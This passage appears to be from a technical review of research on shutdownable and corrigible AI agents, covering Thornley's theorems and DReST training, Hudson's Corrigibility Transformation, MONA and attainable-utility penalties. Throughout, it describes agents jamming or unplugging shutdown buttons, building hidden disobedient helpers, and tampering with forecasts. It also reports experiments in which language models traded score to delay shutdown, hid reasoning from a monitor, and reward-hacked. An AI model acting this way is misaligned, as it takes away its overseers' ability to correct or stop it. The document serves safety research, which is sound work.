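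This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's next theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have one. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds *Completeness*, which requires the agent, for any two lotteries, either to prefer one or to rank them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it ranks a short life with 3 facts equal to a long life with 2, then adding a fact to either life breaks the tie. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

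Thornley's last theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, which requires little patience, and places no value on a final step without discoveries. It then prefers finding 0 facts followed by 101 to finding 50 and shutting down, so it would give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness, some patience, and indifference between lives with the same achievements at every step and the same time of shutdown.

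### Which condition to break

| Proposal | Condition given up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Option Set Independence | The agent neglects the button |
| An aversion to tampering | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The aversion may be too narrow or too weak |
| An impatient agent | Patience | The agent is less useful |
| Preferences only between equally long lives | Completeness | Uncertain outcomes need further principles |

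Shutdown-seeking agents do what the theorem about the button predicts for agents that prefer the pressed outcome. In the off-switch game, a request to stop changes which outcome the robot prefers.

An aversion to tampering may cover only the methods that developers trained against, which is the same weakness that Soares and colleagues found in penalties. Thornley adds that nobody could tell whether an agent had learned a general aversion or several specific ones. Even an agent with a general aversion might tamper if it found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals that way.

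Thorstad accepts the proofs but denies that they describe an agent that somebody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a human can request shutdown. A request gives the agent evidence of danger, and it also means that tampering goes against that person's wishes. An agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent between tampering and not tampering before a request but not after one, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without any special training.

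Thorstad responds to Thornley's doubts about training such an aversion by arguing that developers need to train it separately only if the agent is otherwise disposed to ignore people's wishes even when a catastrophe is at stake. Thornley argues that agents won't always do what people want, which is a much weaker claim. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish the stronger claim. But the theorems still apply to any agent that meets the conditions and prefers to keep running after it has heard the request, as the parcel robot does. Thornley intends his solution for that case, as a safeguard if attempts to give the agent good goals fail.

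Thorstad makes a similar objection to Krakovna and Kramár's extension of the counting theorems to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramár assume, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, so the swapping argument still works in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad objects that training also shapes behaviour in situations it didn't include. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, however many other things it could do with the snake.

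### A separate ranking for each length

Thornley proposes to give up Completeness. Under his condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of lives that end after the same number of steps, but none between lives of different lengths. "Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

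Under utility indifference, the payment has to change whenever the value of continuing to run changes. Under POST, no improvement to the longer life makes the agent prefer it to the shorter one. The agent chooses at random between a short life with 10 parcels and a long one with 20, and still does so if the long one has 2,000. These preferences cannot come from a single scale of value, so no ordinary utility function represents them.

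Suppose the parcel robot sorts one parcel per step and will shut down after either 10 or 20 steps. Jamming the button makes the longer life more likely but takes time the robot could have spent sorting one parcel.

| | Shutdown after 10 steps | Shutdown after 20 steps | Chance of the longer life | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Jam the button | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

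A robot that maximises expected parcels jams the button. A robot with same-length preferences compares only the entries within each column, where jamming always means one fewer parcel. The only reason to jam is that a long life yields 19 parcels and a short one yields 10, and this robot never compares the two.

### When the length is uncertain

POST alone doesn't settle this choice, because it applies only to choices between guaranteed outcomes, and the robot is choosing between lotteries. If the robot could choose between a guaranteed 10-step life with 10 parcels and a guaranteed 20-step life with 19, it would choose at random, so it would sometimes give something up for the longer life.

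Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore add the principle that an agent with no preference between two lotteries will avoid giving anything up to shift probability between them. They compare an agent that violates this principle to a person who freely chooses to decide something by a coin flip and then pays to bias the coin. Together, POST and this principle lead to a condition called *Neutrality*. If two lotteries make the same lengths possible, and one of them is better at some length and no worse at any other, the agent always chooses that one. In the case shown in the table, the agent leaves the button alone.

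Both lotteries must cover the same lengths of life. Thornley and colleagues show that an agent ends up with circular preferences if it also compares lotteries with only partly overlapping lengths by counting the cases in which one does better. Each row below gives the money that an agent earns for its user in three equally likely cases, with the length of its life in brackets.

| Lottery | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
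|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 (1 step) | $3 (1 step) | $3 (1 step) |
| B | $2 (1 step) | $2 (1 step) | $5 (2 steps) |
| C | $1 (1 step) | $4 (2 steps) | $4 (2 steps) |
| D | $3 (2 steps) | $3 (2 steps) | $3 (2 steps) |
| E | $5 (1 step) | $2 (2 steps) | $2 (2 steps) |
| F | $4 (1 step) | $4 (1 step) | $1 (2 steps) |

A does better than B in two cases, and in the remaining case their lengths differ, so the agent has no preference. The same is true of B against C, and so on down to F against A. If the agent preferred the better lottery in each pair, its preferences would form a cycle. To avoid this, it must have no preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

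If jamming the shutdown button made one length of life impossible, the robot would again choose at random and would sometimes jam it. Thornley and colleagues reply that the real world is uncertain enough that every available option leaves some chance of each length.

Their proof that the agent never resists shutdown also assumes that resisting puts it at a disadvantage. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of complying that has the same possible lengths of life, is better at some length and is worse at none. Any disadvantage is enough, however small, so this condition is much easier to meet than a requirement to balance two values exactly. But if jamming the button has no disadvantage, the robot may jam it at random. If scrapping the button frees up parts that help the robot sort faster, as in Carey's profitable detour, resisting is better at every length and the robot resists.

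### A reward for varying the length

Thornley and colleagues train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment, and its reward shrinks when it repeats a length it has already used often. In episode $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N_i(\ell) - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}.$$

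$N_i(\ell)$ is the number of earlier episodes in the series that had the length $\ell$ the agent has now chosen, and $k$ is the number of lengths available. If the agent had used all lengths equally, each would have come up $(i-1)/k$ times so far. The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so the first factor is below 1 if the agent has chosen this length more often than that, and above 1 if it has chosen it less often. Dividing by $m$, the highest total value the agent could collect in a life of that length, puts short and long lives on the same scale.

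Take two lengths, $\lambda = 0.9$ and an agent that always collects everything it can, so that $c/m$ adds up to 1 in each episode. Over four episodes it earns:

| Lengths chosen | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, long, long, long | 1 | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 3.70 |
| Long, short, long, short | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 1.054 | 4.11 |

Alternating between long and short lives would earn a high reward, but the agent can't do it, because the episodes look identical and it doesn't remember the earlier ones. It can only choose a probability of taking the long life and use it in every episode. If that probability is 1, it earns 3.70. At 75% it earns 3.93 on average, and at 50% it earns 4.01, the maximum. It still has a reason to collect as many coins as it can at either length, since collecting half as many would halve the reward. Thornley and colleagues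 prove that, in any series of more than one episode, every optimal policy chooses all lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

The result depends on the agent not remembering earlier episodes. An agent that could tell the episodes apart would earn more by alternating between its options, and would then have a definite preference in each episode.

### Gridworld experiments

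Thornley and colleagues tested the reward on small grids. In their main example, an episode lasts 4 steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds another 4. The grid has three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. In the best short life, the agent collects the coin worth 2, and in the best long life, it collects the coin worth 3.

They score each policy in two ways, where $C$ is the value of the coins collected, with later coins discounted:

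$$\text{usefulness} = \sum_\ell \Pr(\ell)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid \ell]}{\max \mathbb{E}[C \mid \ell]}, \qquad \text{neutrality} = -\sum_\ell \Pr(\ell)\log_2 \Pr(\ell).$$

The usefulness score is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those available at the length it chose. The neutrality score measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.

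The team trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 episodes. They used REINFORCE, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Standard Q-learning would not have worked because it can't learn to choose at random. The DReST agents averaged 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness, while the ordinary agents averaged 0.199 and 0.936. The DReST agents pressed the delay button about half the time, and the ordinary agents nearly always pressed it. Both groups learned to collect coins about equally fast.

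In a large environment nobody will know $m$ exactly, so the team also left it out. They fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the value of the coin available at the other length. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. At a score of 0.5, the agent's choice is already quite lopsided, with one length chosen about 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that even a biased random choice is enough for their purposes, because an agent would still waste effort by trying to bias the choice further.

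### Larger agents and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many grids, then tested them on grids they had not seen. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, but to the team's surprise, the DReST agents were more useful on the new grids, by 11% with PPO and 17% with A2C. The team suspects that random choices kept the DReST agents from overfitting, which means learning the training grids too specifically.

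They also trained four language models on 2,048 written scenarios. In one scenario, the model must analyse data for an economist. It can shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3 out of 10, or shut down after 100,000 steps and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. DReST rewards it for choosing at random between the 5 and the 9 and avoiding the 3 and the 7. An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* replaced the original language-model results, which had depended partly on the order of the options. The team reran the experiments with bigger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason briefly before each answer.

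On new kinds of task, the retrained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality. Choosing by a fair coin flip would score only about 0.90 on this test, because the team estimated the score from eight answers per scenario. Models trained with an ordinary reward scored at most 0.06. All the models nearly always chose the better work between options of the same length.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to change the time of shutdown, a choice they had not been trained on. In one scenario, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of an early shutdown and a 35% chance of a late one. It would score 3 with an early shutdown and 9 with a late one. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75% but lowers both scores by 2. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score at each length, so it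 violates Neutrality. The team also ran a version in which this kind of trade raised the expected score by at most 0.6. The table shows how often the models made the trade.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
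| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced the rate in every model, and added randomness doesn't fully explain the reduction. Randomness would push the rates towards 50%, but two models fell below 50% when the gain was small. When paying would have lowered both the scores and the expected score, the DReST models paid only 3% to 8% of the time.

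Still, an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never accept a loss to shift probability between lengths, and in the main test these models did so in about two-thirds of cases or more. They had largely learned to choose at random between lengths, so most of the failure probably lies in the next step of the argument, from choices between certain lives to choices that involve chance. A model can choose at random in the first kind and still maximise its expected score in the second. Thornley and colleagues expect competent agents not to flip a coin and then pay to bias it, but these models often do the equivalent. The test also consists only of written choices, and the answers have no consequences for the model.

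### Can such preferences last?

An agent with incomplete preferences seems open to exploitation. Suppose the robot is due a 20-step life with 20 parcels. It has no preference between that and a 10-step life with 10 parcels, so it may accept a swap. It may then swap again for a 20-step life with 19 parcels, which is worse than the life it started with. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that foresaw it might protect itself by filling the gaps in its preferences, and a complete ranking would bring back the incentive to resist shutdown.

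Thornley replies that the robot can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any life that is worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past offers affect present choices. Thornley answers that engineers need only care whether an agent can behave this way, and it plainly can. Sticking to such a plan prevents the money pump, but developers have to train this disposition as well.

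Ordinary training may threaten these preferences more than clever traders do. In the update by Cullen's team, training with an ordinary reward lowered Qwen3-14B's neutrality score from 0.23 to 0.03. This shows that a plain task reward pushes a model away from neutrality when longer lives allow better work. It doesn't show how quickly later training would undo DReST, because the model had no earlier DReST training.

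Thornley thinks POST will be easier to instil than good goals or a general aversion to tampering. The length of an episode is easy to observe, so developers can reward it accurately, and a simple rule is more likely to carry over to new situations. In the language models, random choice between lengths did carry over to new tasks, which gives this view some support.

### Very unlikely lengths

Hudson, who proposed a rival method in 2025, objects that very unlikely events can drive the choices of such an agent. Suppose a stacking technique gains the robot 100 parcels if it shuts down within a year, which is almost certain, but loses it 10,000 parcels if it runs for fifty years, which has a one-in-a-million chance. An ordinary agent subtracts an expected loss of 0.01 parcels from an expected gain of nearly 100 and uses the technique. Neutrality does not determine whether the agent uses it, because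 the technique is better for some lifespans and worse for another.

Under Thornley's stronger principle for such cases, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If every length counts equally, the unlikely fifty-year life can outweigh the likely ones. A designer could give it less weight, for instance by weighting each length by its probability when the robot leaves the button alone. The robot would have to apply the same weights to every option, or it could gain by changing the probabilities.

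Neutrality applies only when both options give some chance to the same lengths of life. Thornley relies on small remaining chances to meet this condition, since unlikely lengths are hard to rule out completely.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects to the proposal itself on the grounds that an agent can often do more good in a longer life. In the main gridworld example, an agent that always takes the long life collects a coin worth 3, while one that splits its choices evenly averages 2.5. Both can have a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each life only with others of the same length. If the long life offered a coin worth 1,000, the DReST agent would still take the short life half the time. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that it is justified unless somebody first shows that agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

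Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley argues in defence that deployed agents will be uncertain how long they will run, and that agents satisfying Neutrality will then do the best work they can however long they last, instead of choosing a length at random. That answers only part of the objection. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, the robot would not give up a single parcel to recharge, even when its operator would trade one parcel for another day's work. The operator would have to charge it herself or define shutdown more narrowly.

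Neutrality also doesn't cover successors. In a discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, the team concedes that an agent with same-length preferences would build subagents if they helped enough at every length. The team adds that an exact copy would be neutral too, and that the agent would not use resources to hide its subagents to delay its own shutdown. However, hiding a subagent could also keep people from switching it off. If that means more parcels get sorted however long the robot itself runs, Neutrality gives the robot no reason to be open about what it has built.

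## Rewarding what the agent would have earned by refusing correction

An agent with same-length preferences ignores the value of extra working time. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first version October 2025) keeps the full value of the task and tries to remove only the gain from avoiding correction. The proposal covers changes of goal as well as shutdown. The two have much the same effect, since an agent with a new goal stops working towards the old one.

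### A definition of a corrigible goal

In Hudson's model, a goal is a reward function together with a discount factor. The agent's current goal is part of the state, so events in the world can change it. An update is a change of goal that people request through a channel the designers have designated, such as a shutdown button. A goal is corrigible if a guarantee that it would survive such requests never changes which actions are optimal:

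$$A^*(s; P) = A^*(s; P_C) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every set of states } C.$$

$A^*(s;P)$ is the set of optimal actions in state $s$ under the transition probabilities $P$. The transition probabilities $P_C$ are the same as $P$, except that updates leave the goal unchanged in the states in $C$.

Suppose the parcel robot's remaining work is worth 10, stopping is worth 0, and a shutdown request comes with probability 0.5. The robot can unplug the shutdown button, which reduces its reward by 1. Unplugging the button is worth 9 and leaving it alone is worth 5 on average, so the robot unplugs it. If requests had no effect, leaving the button alone would be worth 10, and the robot would do that instead. Guaranteeing that requests have no effect changes the robot's best action, so the goal is not corrigible.

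The definition constrains the agent's incentives but doesn't by itself require obedience. A robot with a small built-in reward for refusing requests could satisfy it, as long as it would refuse just as readily when the requests had no effect. The definition also lets the agent avoid any loss of its goal that doesn't come through a designated channel. This is useful because the robot can resist a thief who tries to reprogram it, and has a reason to recharge when its battery runs low.

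### Building the reward

Hudson turns an ordinary goal $G$ into a corrigible one in four steps.

1. Make the agent myopic, and pay it the old action value $Q_G(s,a)$ as the immediate reward for each action. It behaves as before, because $Q_G$ already includes the expected future reward. The robot still unplugs the button, since that pays 9 and leaving it alone pays 5.
2. Give the agent a free way to reject updates. Each action now has two parts: a base action $a$, such as sorting or unplugging, and a choice $i$, where 0 rejects any update that arrives during the action and 1 accepts it. Sorting while rejecting is worth 10, so the robot no longer has a reason to spend 1 on unplugging.
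3. Pay every action as if the agent had rejected updates. Sorting now pays 10 whether the robot rejects or accepts, so it is indifferent between the two.
4. Add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting, which breaks the tie.

The final reward, with a discount factor of 0, is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G^{\pi^{**}}(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1].$$

Here $a_0$ is the base action combined with rejection, and the last term is $\delta$ if the agent accepts and 0 if it doesn't. The policy $\pi^{**}$ means that the forecast assumes the agent will go on pursuing the original goal afterwards. With $\delta = 0.1$, the robot's four options look like this:

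| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and reject | 10 | 10 |
| Sort and accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplug and reject | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot sorts parcels, leaves the button plugged in and accepts a request if one comes. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not anyone asks, so it has no reason to provoke a request.

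Like utility indifference, this method gives the agent credit for a future it may not have. A utility-indifferent agent can gain by inflating the forecast that determines its reward. Hudson avoids this by giving the reward after the agent chooses an action but before the agent carries it out. Tampering then comes too late to raise the current reward, and a myopic agent ignores later rewards. Hudson proves that the same timing removes an agent's incentive to rewrite its goal, even if it has learned the wrong values for states in which it has a different goal.

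### How much protection this gives

Under the original goal, the robot gained by unplugging the button whenever unplugging lost it less reward than it expected to lose from a request. Under the new reward, it gains only if unplugging itself adds reward. The margin in favor of leaving the button plugged in equals the reward lost by unplugging, which is 1 here, however patient the robot is and however likely the request. A bigger $\delta$ doesn't widen the margin, because a robot that unplugs the button can collect the bonus too.

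An error in the forecasts can eliminate this margin. If the robot estimates sorting at 8.8 instead of 10 but correctly estimates unplugging at 9, the new rewards for accepting are 8.9 and 9.1, so it unplugs. Any error above 1 in the difference between the two forecasts has this effect. The smallest such error is a little over 10% of the task's value here, but it would be only a little over 1% if the remaining work were worth 100.

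The choice between accepting and rejecting is much more robust to forecast errors. Both rewards use the same forecast, so any error cancels out and the reward for accepting is still $\delta$ higher. The transformation therefore protects obedience to a request better than it protects the equipment that delivers the request.

The robot is indifferent to sabotage that doesn't change its reward. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel reduces the robot's reward at least slightly. If sabotage increases its reward, as in Carey's detour that put the button's hardware to another use, the robot carries it out. This doesn't violate the definition, because the robot would do the same if its goal were certain to survive. Like a utility-indifferent agent, the robot has no reason to give up reward to repair the button.

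### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem applies to every "basic" goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The transformed version of such a goal is corrigible, and it has an optimal policy that takes the same base actions as the original goal's optimal policy and earns the same expected task reward up to the first update request.

The claim about performance also requires that an action have the same effects whichever goal the agent holds, apart from some chance that the goal persists. This condition fails if, for example, people treat corrigible agents differently. Hudson expects such differences to favour corrigible agents, because people are probably more willing to cooperate with them. The theorem also holds in POMDPs if the agent can observe its own goal.

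The baseline is an agent that can already reject updates without losing any reward. A robot without that option would unplug the button and get 9. The transformed robot gets 10 if no request comes, because it no longer wastes effort on protecting itself.

But the forecast assumes that the agent rejects requests to stop, so the agent doesn't prepare for being stopped. Suppose a robot can move a pallet quickly, for a value of 10, or slowly, for 9.5. If it stops halfway through the quick method, the pallet falls and causes damage, for a value of $-20$. Stopping halfway through the slow method does no harm and has a value of 0. If there is a 50% chance of a request to stop halfway, a robot that expected to obey would value the quick method at $-5$ and the slow one at 4.75. The transformed robot compares 10.1 with 9.6 and picks the quick method.

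Carey and Everitt's definition of human control requires an agent to avoid causing harm when it shuts down. Hudson suggests that the original goal can prevent this harm. In this example, a penalty for dropping pallets wouldn't help, because the pallet never falls in the forecast future. The designer would have to penalise holding a pallet in a position where it would fall if the agent stopped.

### Agents that the agent creates

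A corrigible robot might still build helpers that ignore shutdown requests. An obedient helper may take more resources to build, and it may do less work because people can stop it. Suppose a helper adds 3 to the robot's task value if it keeps running and nothing if it is stopped, there is a 50% chance that somebody will ask it to stop, and making it obedient uses resources worth 0.2. A disobedient helper is then worth 3 and an obedient one is worth 1.3 on average.

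Hudson extends the free option to reject updates to every agent the first one creates, and to every agent those create in turn. An update to a helper then needs the consent of the helper and all its predecessors. As before, the reward assumes that they all reject, so the chance that somebody stops the helper no longer reduces its forecast value. The obedient helper is now worth 2.8 and differs from the disobedient one only in building cost. A penalty for creating disobedient agents offsets that difference, and it must be larger than the most the agent could gain by creating one in any state.

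A smaller gap also makes loopholes less attractive. The robot would give up as much as 1.7 in value to build something that escaped the penalty on a technicality if the gap were 1.7, but at most 0.2 if the gap were 0.2.

The theorem for this version assumes a complete list of the actions that create disobedient agents. Hudson acknowledges that writing this list requires a definition of what counts as creating an agent, which nobody has yet, and that the mechanism for vetoing updates to distant helpers may be hard to build.

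### Two gridworld experiments

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile shuts the agent down with 90% probability, and each has a button that disables the tile. One tile represents a designated channel, whose signal the agent can reject. The other represents an improper shutdown, which the agent is supposed to disable. Hudson trained agents in five ways, with 64 runs for each method, after showing them efficient routes. The table gives the results when both tiles were active.

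| Training | Accepted shutdown | Rejected it | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutdown | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% |
| No option to reject | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% |

Since the tile sends a signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted nearly every request. When the designated tile was already off, they reached the target in every run. The agents that couldn't reject requests mostly prevented them instead, which supports Hudson's reason for adding the option to reject them.

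The comparison with rewarding shutdown is less informative. Reaching the target earned a reward of only 32, so agents offered an extra 128 for shutdown should have accepted every request. They rejected most of them, so they had not learned the best policy for their own reward. The experiment shows that the transformed reward was easier to learn from in the time allowed.

In the second experiment, agents collected fruit and got a reward of 1 for each piece, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. When fruit covered 60% of the relevant tiles, the transformed agents accepted the change in 97.7% of test runs and the ordinary ones in 5.1%. Agents that couldn't reject the change avoided supervised fruit, picking an average of 0.33 pieces per run, compared with 7.82 for the ordinary agents. Agents given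 a large extra reward for accepting did so in 96.4% of runs. When fruit covered only 20% of the tiles, their acceptance rate fell to 74.4%, while the transformed agents' rate was still 95.0%.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a test with language models writing code. Describing the transformed goal in the prompt sharply reduced how often the models disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. This shows that models can follow such a goal when they are told it, but does not test what they would learn from the reward in training.

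### The option to reject has to be real

The forecast $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is about what happens after a rejection. If rejections sometimes fail during training, the agent learns that too. Say a fraction $q$ of them fail. Leaving the button plugged in and rejecting is then worth $10(1 - 0.5q)$, and it beats unplugging only while $q$ is below 0.2. In general, leaving discounting aside, the condition is

$$p\,q\,(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}) < c,$$

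which is the original blocking inequality with the probability of a request multiplied by the failure rate. For work worth 100, more than 2% of failures would be enough to make unplugging pay.

So designers have to build an agent that can overrule its operators, and sometimes let it do so. This makes a backup switch for emergencies hard to add, because a rejection has to override the switch too if it is a designated channel, and the agent has the usual incentive to disable it if it isn't.

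Hudson proposes making real rejections rare. When no request arrives, accepting and rejecting lead to the same outcomes, so the agent can learn the value of rejecting from steps on which it chose to accept. It then needs only occasional real rejections to keep its forecasts accurate. If each request independently had a 1% chance of failing, two in a row would both fail once in 10,000 times. Hudson conjectures that the failure rate could fall towards zero as training goes on, and would also explicitly condition the forecast on the rejection succeeding. That handles a small failure rate, but makes the forecasts depend more on a case the agent rarely encounters.

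Critics also object that the agent must first learn the values of a goal that resists correction, which seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson replies that training can start from a model that already understands the world well, and that the danger of training outside a simulation applies to all advanced AI. This reply is only partly convincing, because most other methods don't require a working veto over shutdown.

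Another problem is that only the forecast for the action the agent takes can be checked against what happens. A forecaster could therefore misreport its forecasts for the other actions to steer the agent towards outcomes that are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, which rewards accuracy and gives neither a reason to prefer that the agent take one action over another.

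### Whether a trained model would follow the reward

The theorem describes an agent that maximises the new reward, but training may produce a model that pursues something else or has no stable goal. Hudson argues that the training signal would still help, because it favours accepting updates over rejecting them for every action and never favours giving up reward to avoid an update. Hudson also argues that a model without coherent goals has less reason to resist. Both points are plausible for a model that starts without a strong goal. But a model already disposed to protect its goal could accept updates during training to keep that goal from being changed.

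Myopia also depends on how the agent reasons about its choices. Hudson assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its present action causes. An agent might instead treat its choice as settling what it does at every other step. It might then tamper with the forecasts now to benefit its later self, expecting its earlier self to have done the same. Hudson thinks training will select against such reasoning by default and that developers could also train against it directly, but is not confident the result would be robust.

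A more practical objection is that developers usually train language models by adjusting the probabilities of actions, not by computing the value of each one. Hudson suggests sampling several actions, averaging their forecast values weighted by their probabilities, and making the actions whose values exceed this average more likely. For a language model, the forecaster could estimate the value of the situation before and after the words that make up an action.

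### Other myopic training and what it costs

Myopia alone would remove the incentive to pay for future survival, as the discount threshold implies, but a robot that counts only the current step won't fetch a trolley now to move parcels later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, solve this with a forecast from an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent maximises

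$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Fetching the trolley pays at once if the overseer can see why it helps.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. It also reduces the incentive to avoid shutdown. A robot that unplugs its shutdown button gets no reward at that step for the parcels it will sort later, so it has a reason to unplug the button only if doing so raises its immediate reward or the overseer approves. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

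Using MONA means accepting a loss of performance. The MONA paper did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the risks from those systems were still limited. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion with the help of a move that baffled experts at the time. A MONA agent would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Hudson's reward doesn't rule out surprising moves, since it uses the agent's own forecast. That forecast includes the value of surviving, which is why Hudson needs the option to reject and MONA doesn't.

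Using the agent's own forecast also gives up MONA's main benefit. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on them. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data. The model hid the nationality in the tone of its summary under ordinary training, but not under MONA. The hidden signals returned when the approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. Hudson's forecasts are also based on outcomes, so a transformed agent would still learn a hack that increased its reward, and would accept a correction only once somebody noticed the hack.

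How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reused a small grid from the original work, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can hack the task by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, ordinary training produced the hack 91.5% of the time, while MONA with a perfect overseer never produced it and got the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, the best run also had no hacking but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain most of the shortfall.

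## Outranking the task: impact penalties and weighted priorities

Hudson's transformation and MONA change how the agent weighs the future. A designer can also leave the task reward alone and add other terms that outweigh it whenever they conflict with it. Unlike the penalties for tampering that Soares and colleagues rejected, an impact penalty needs no list of forbidden methods. It penalizes any action that greatly changes what the agent could achieve afterwards, which includes disabling an off switch by any method.

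### A penalty for changing what is attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP). Besides the task reward $R$, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which need not have anything to do with the task. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent's new reward is

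$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the penalty, which measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the denominator, called the scale, makes the size of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted against the task reward.

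Suppose the parcel robot has $\gamma = 0.9$ and one auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it is running. The operator is about to press the button, and this is the robot's only chance to jam it. If the robot does nothing, it collects 1 and stops. If it jams the button, it runs forever, which is worth 10. The penalty is 9 and the scale is 1, so with $\lambda = 2$ jamming reduces the robot's reward by 18. The parcels it could sort afterwards are worth only 9, so it doesn't jam the button.

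AUP penalizes the absolute value of the change in what the robot can achieve, so gains count as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to jamming, which increases what the robot can achieve. AUP also penalizes a robot that switches itself off unasked, because that reduces what it can achieve.

$\lambda$ is harder to choose than this example suggests. If the press has only a 50% chance of happening, doing nothing is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 5.5$ under the auxiliary reward. The penalty falls to 4.5 and the scale rises to 5.5, so at $\lambda = 2$ jamming loses only 1.64 and gains parcels worth 4.5, and the robot jams the button. When jamming is free and each parcel is worth 1, $\lambda$ has to exceed the scale. For a robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1% chance of a press, $\lambda$ has to be above 99.

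### Gridworlds and SafeLife

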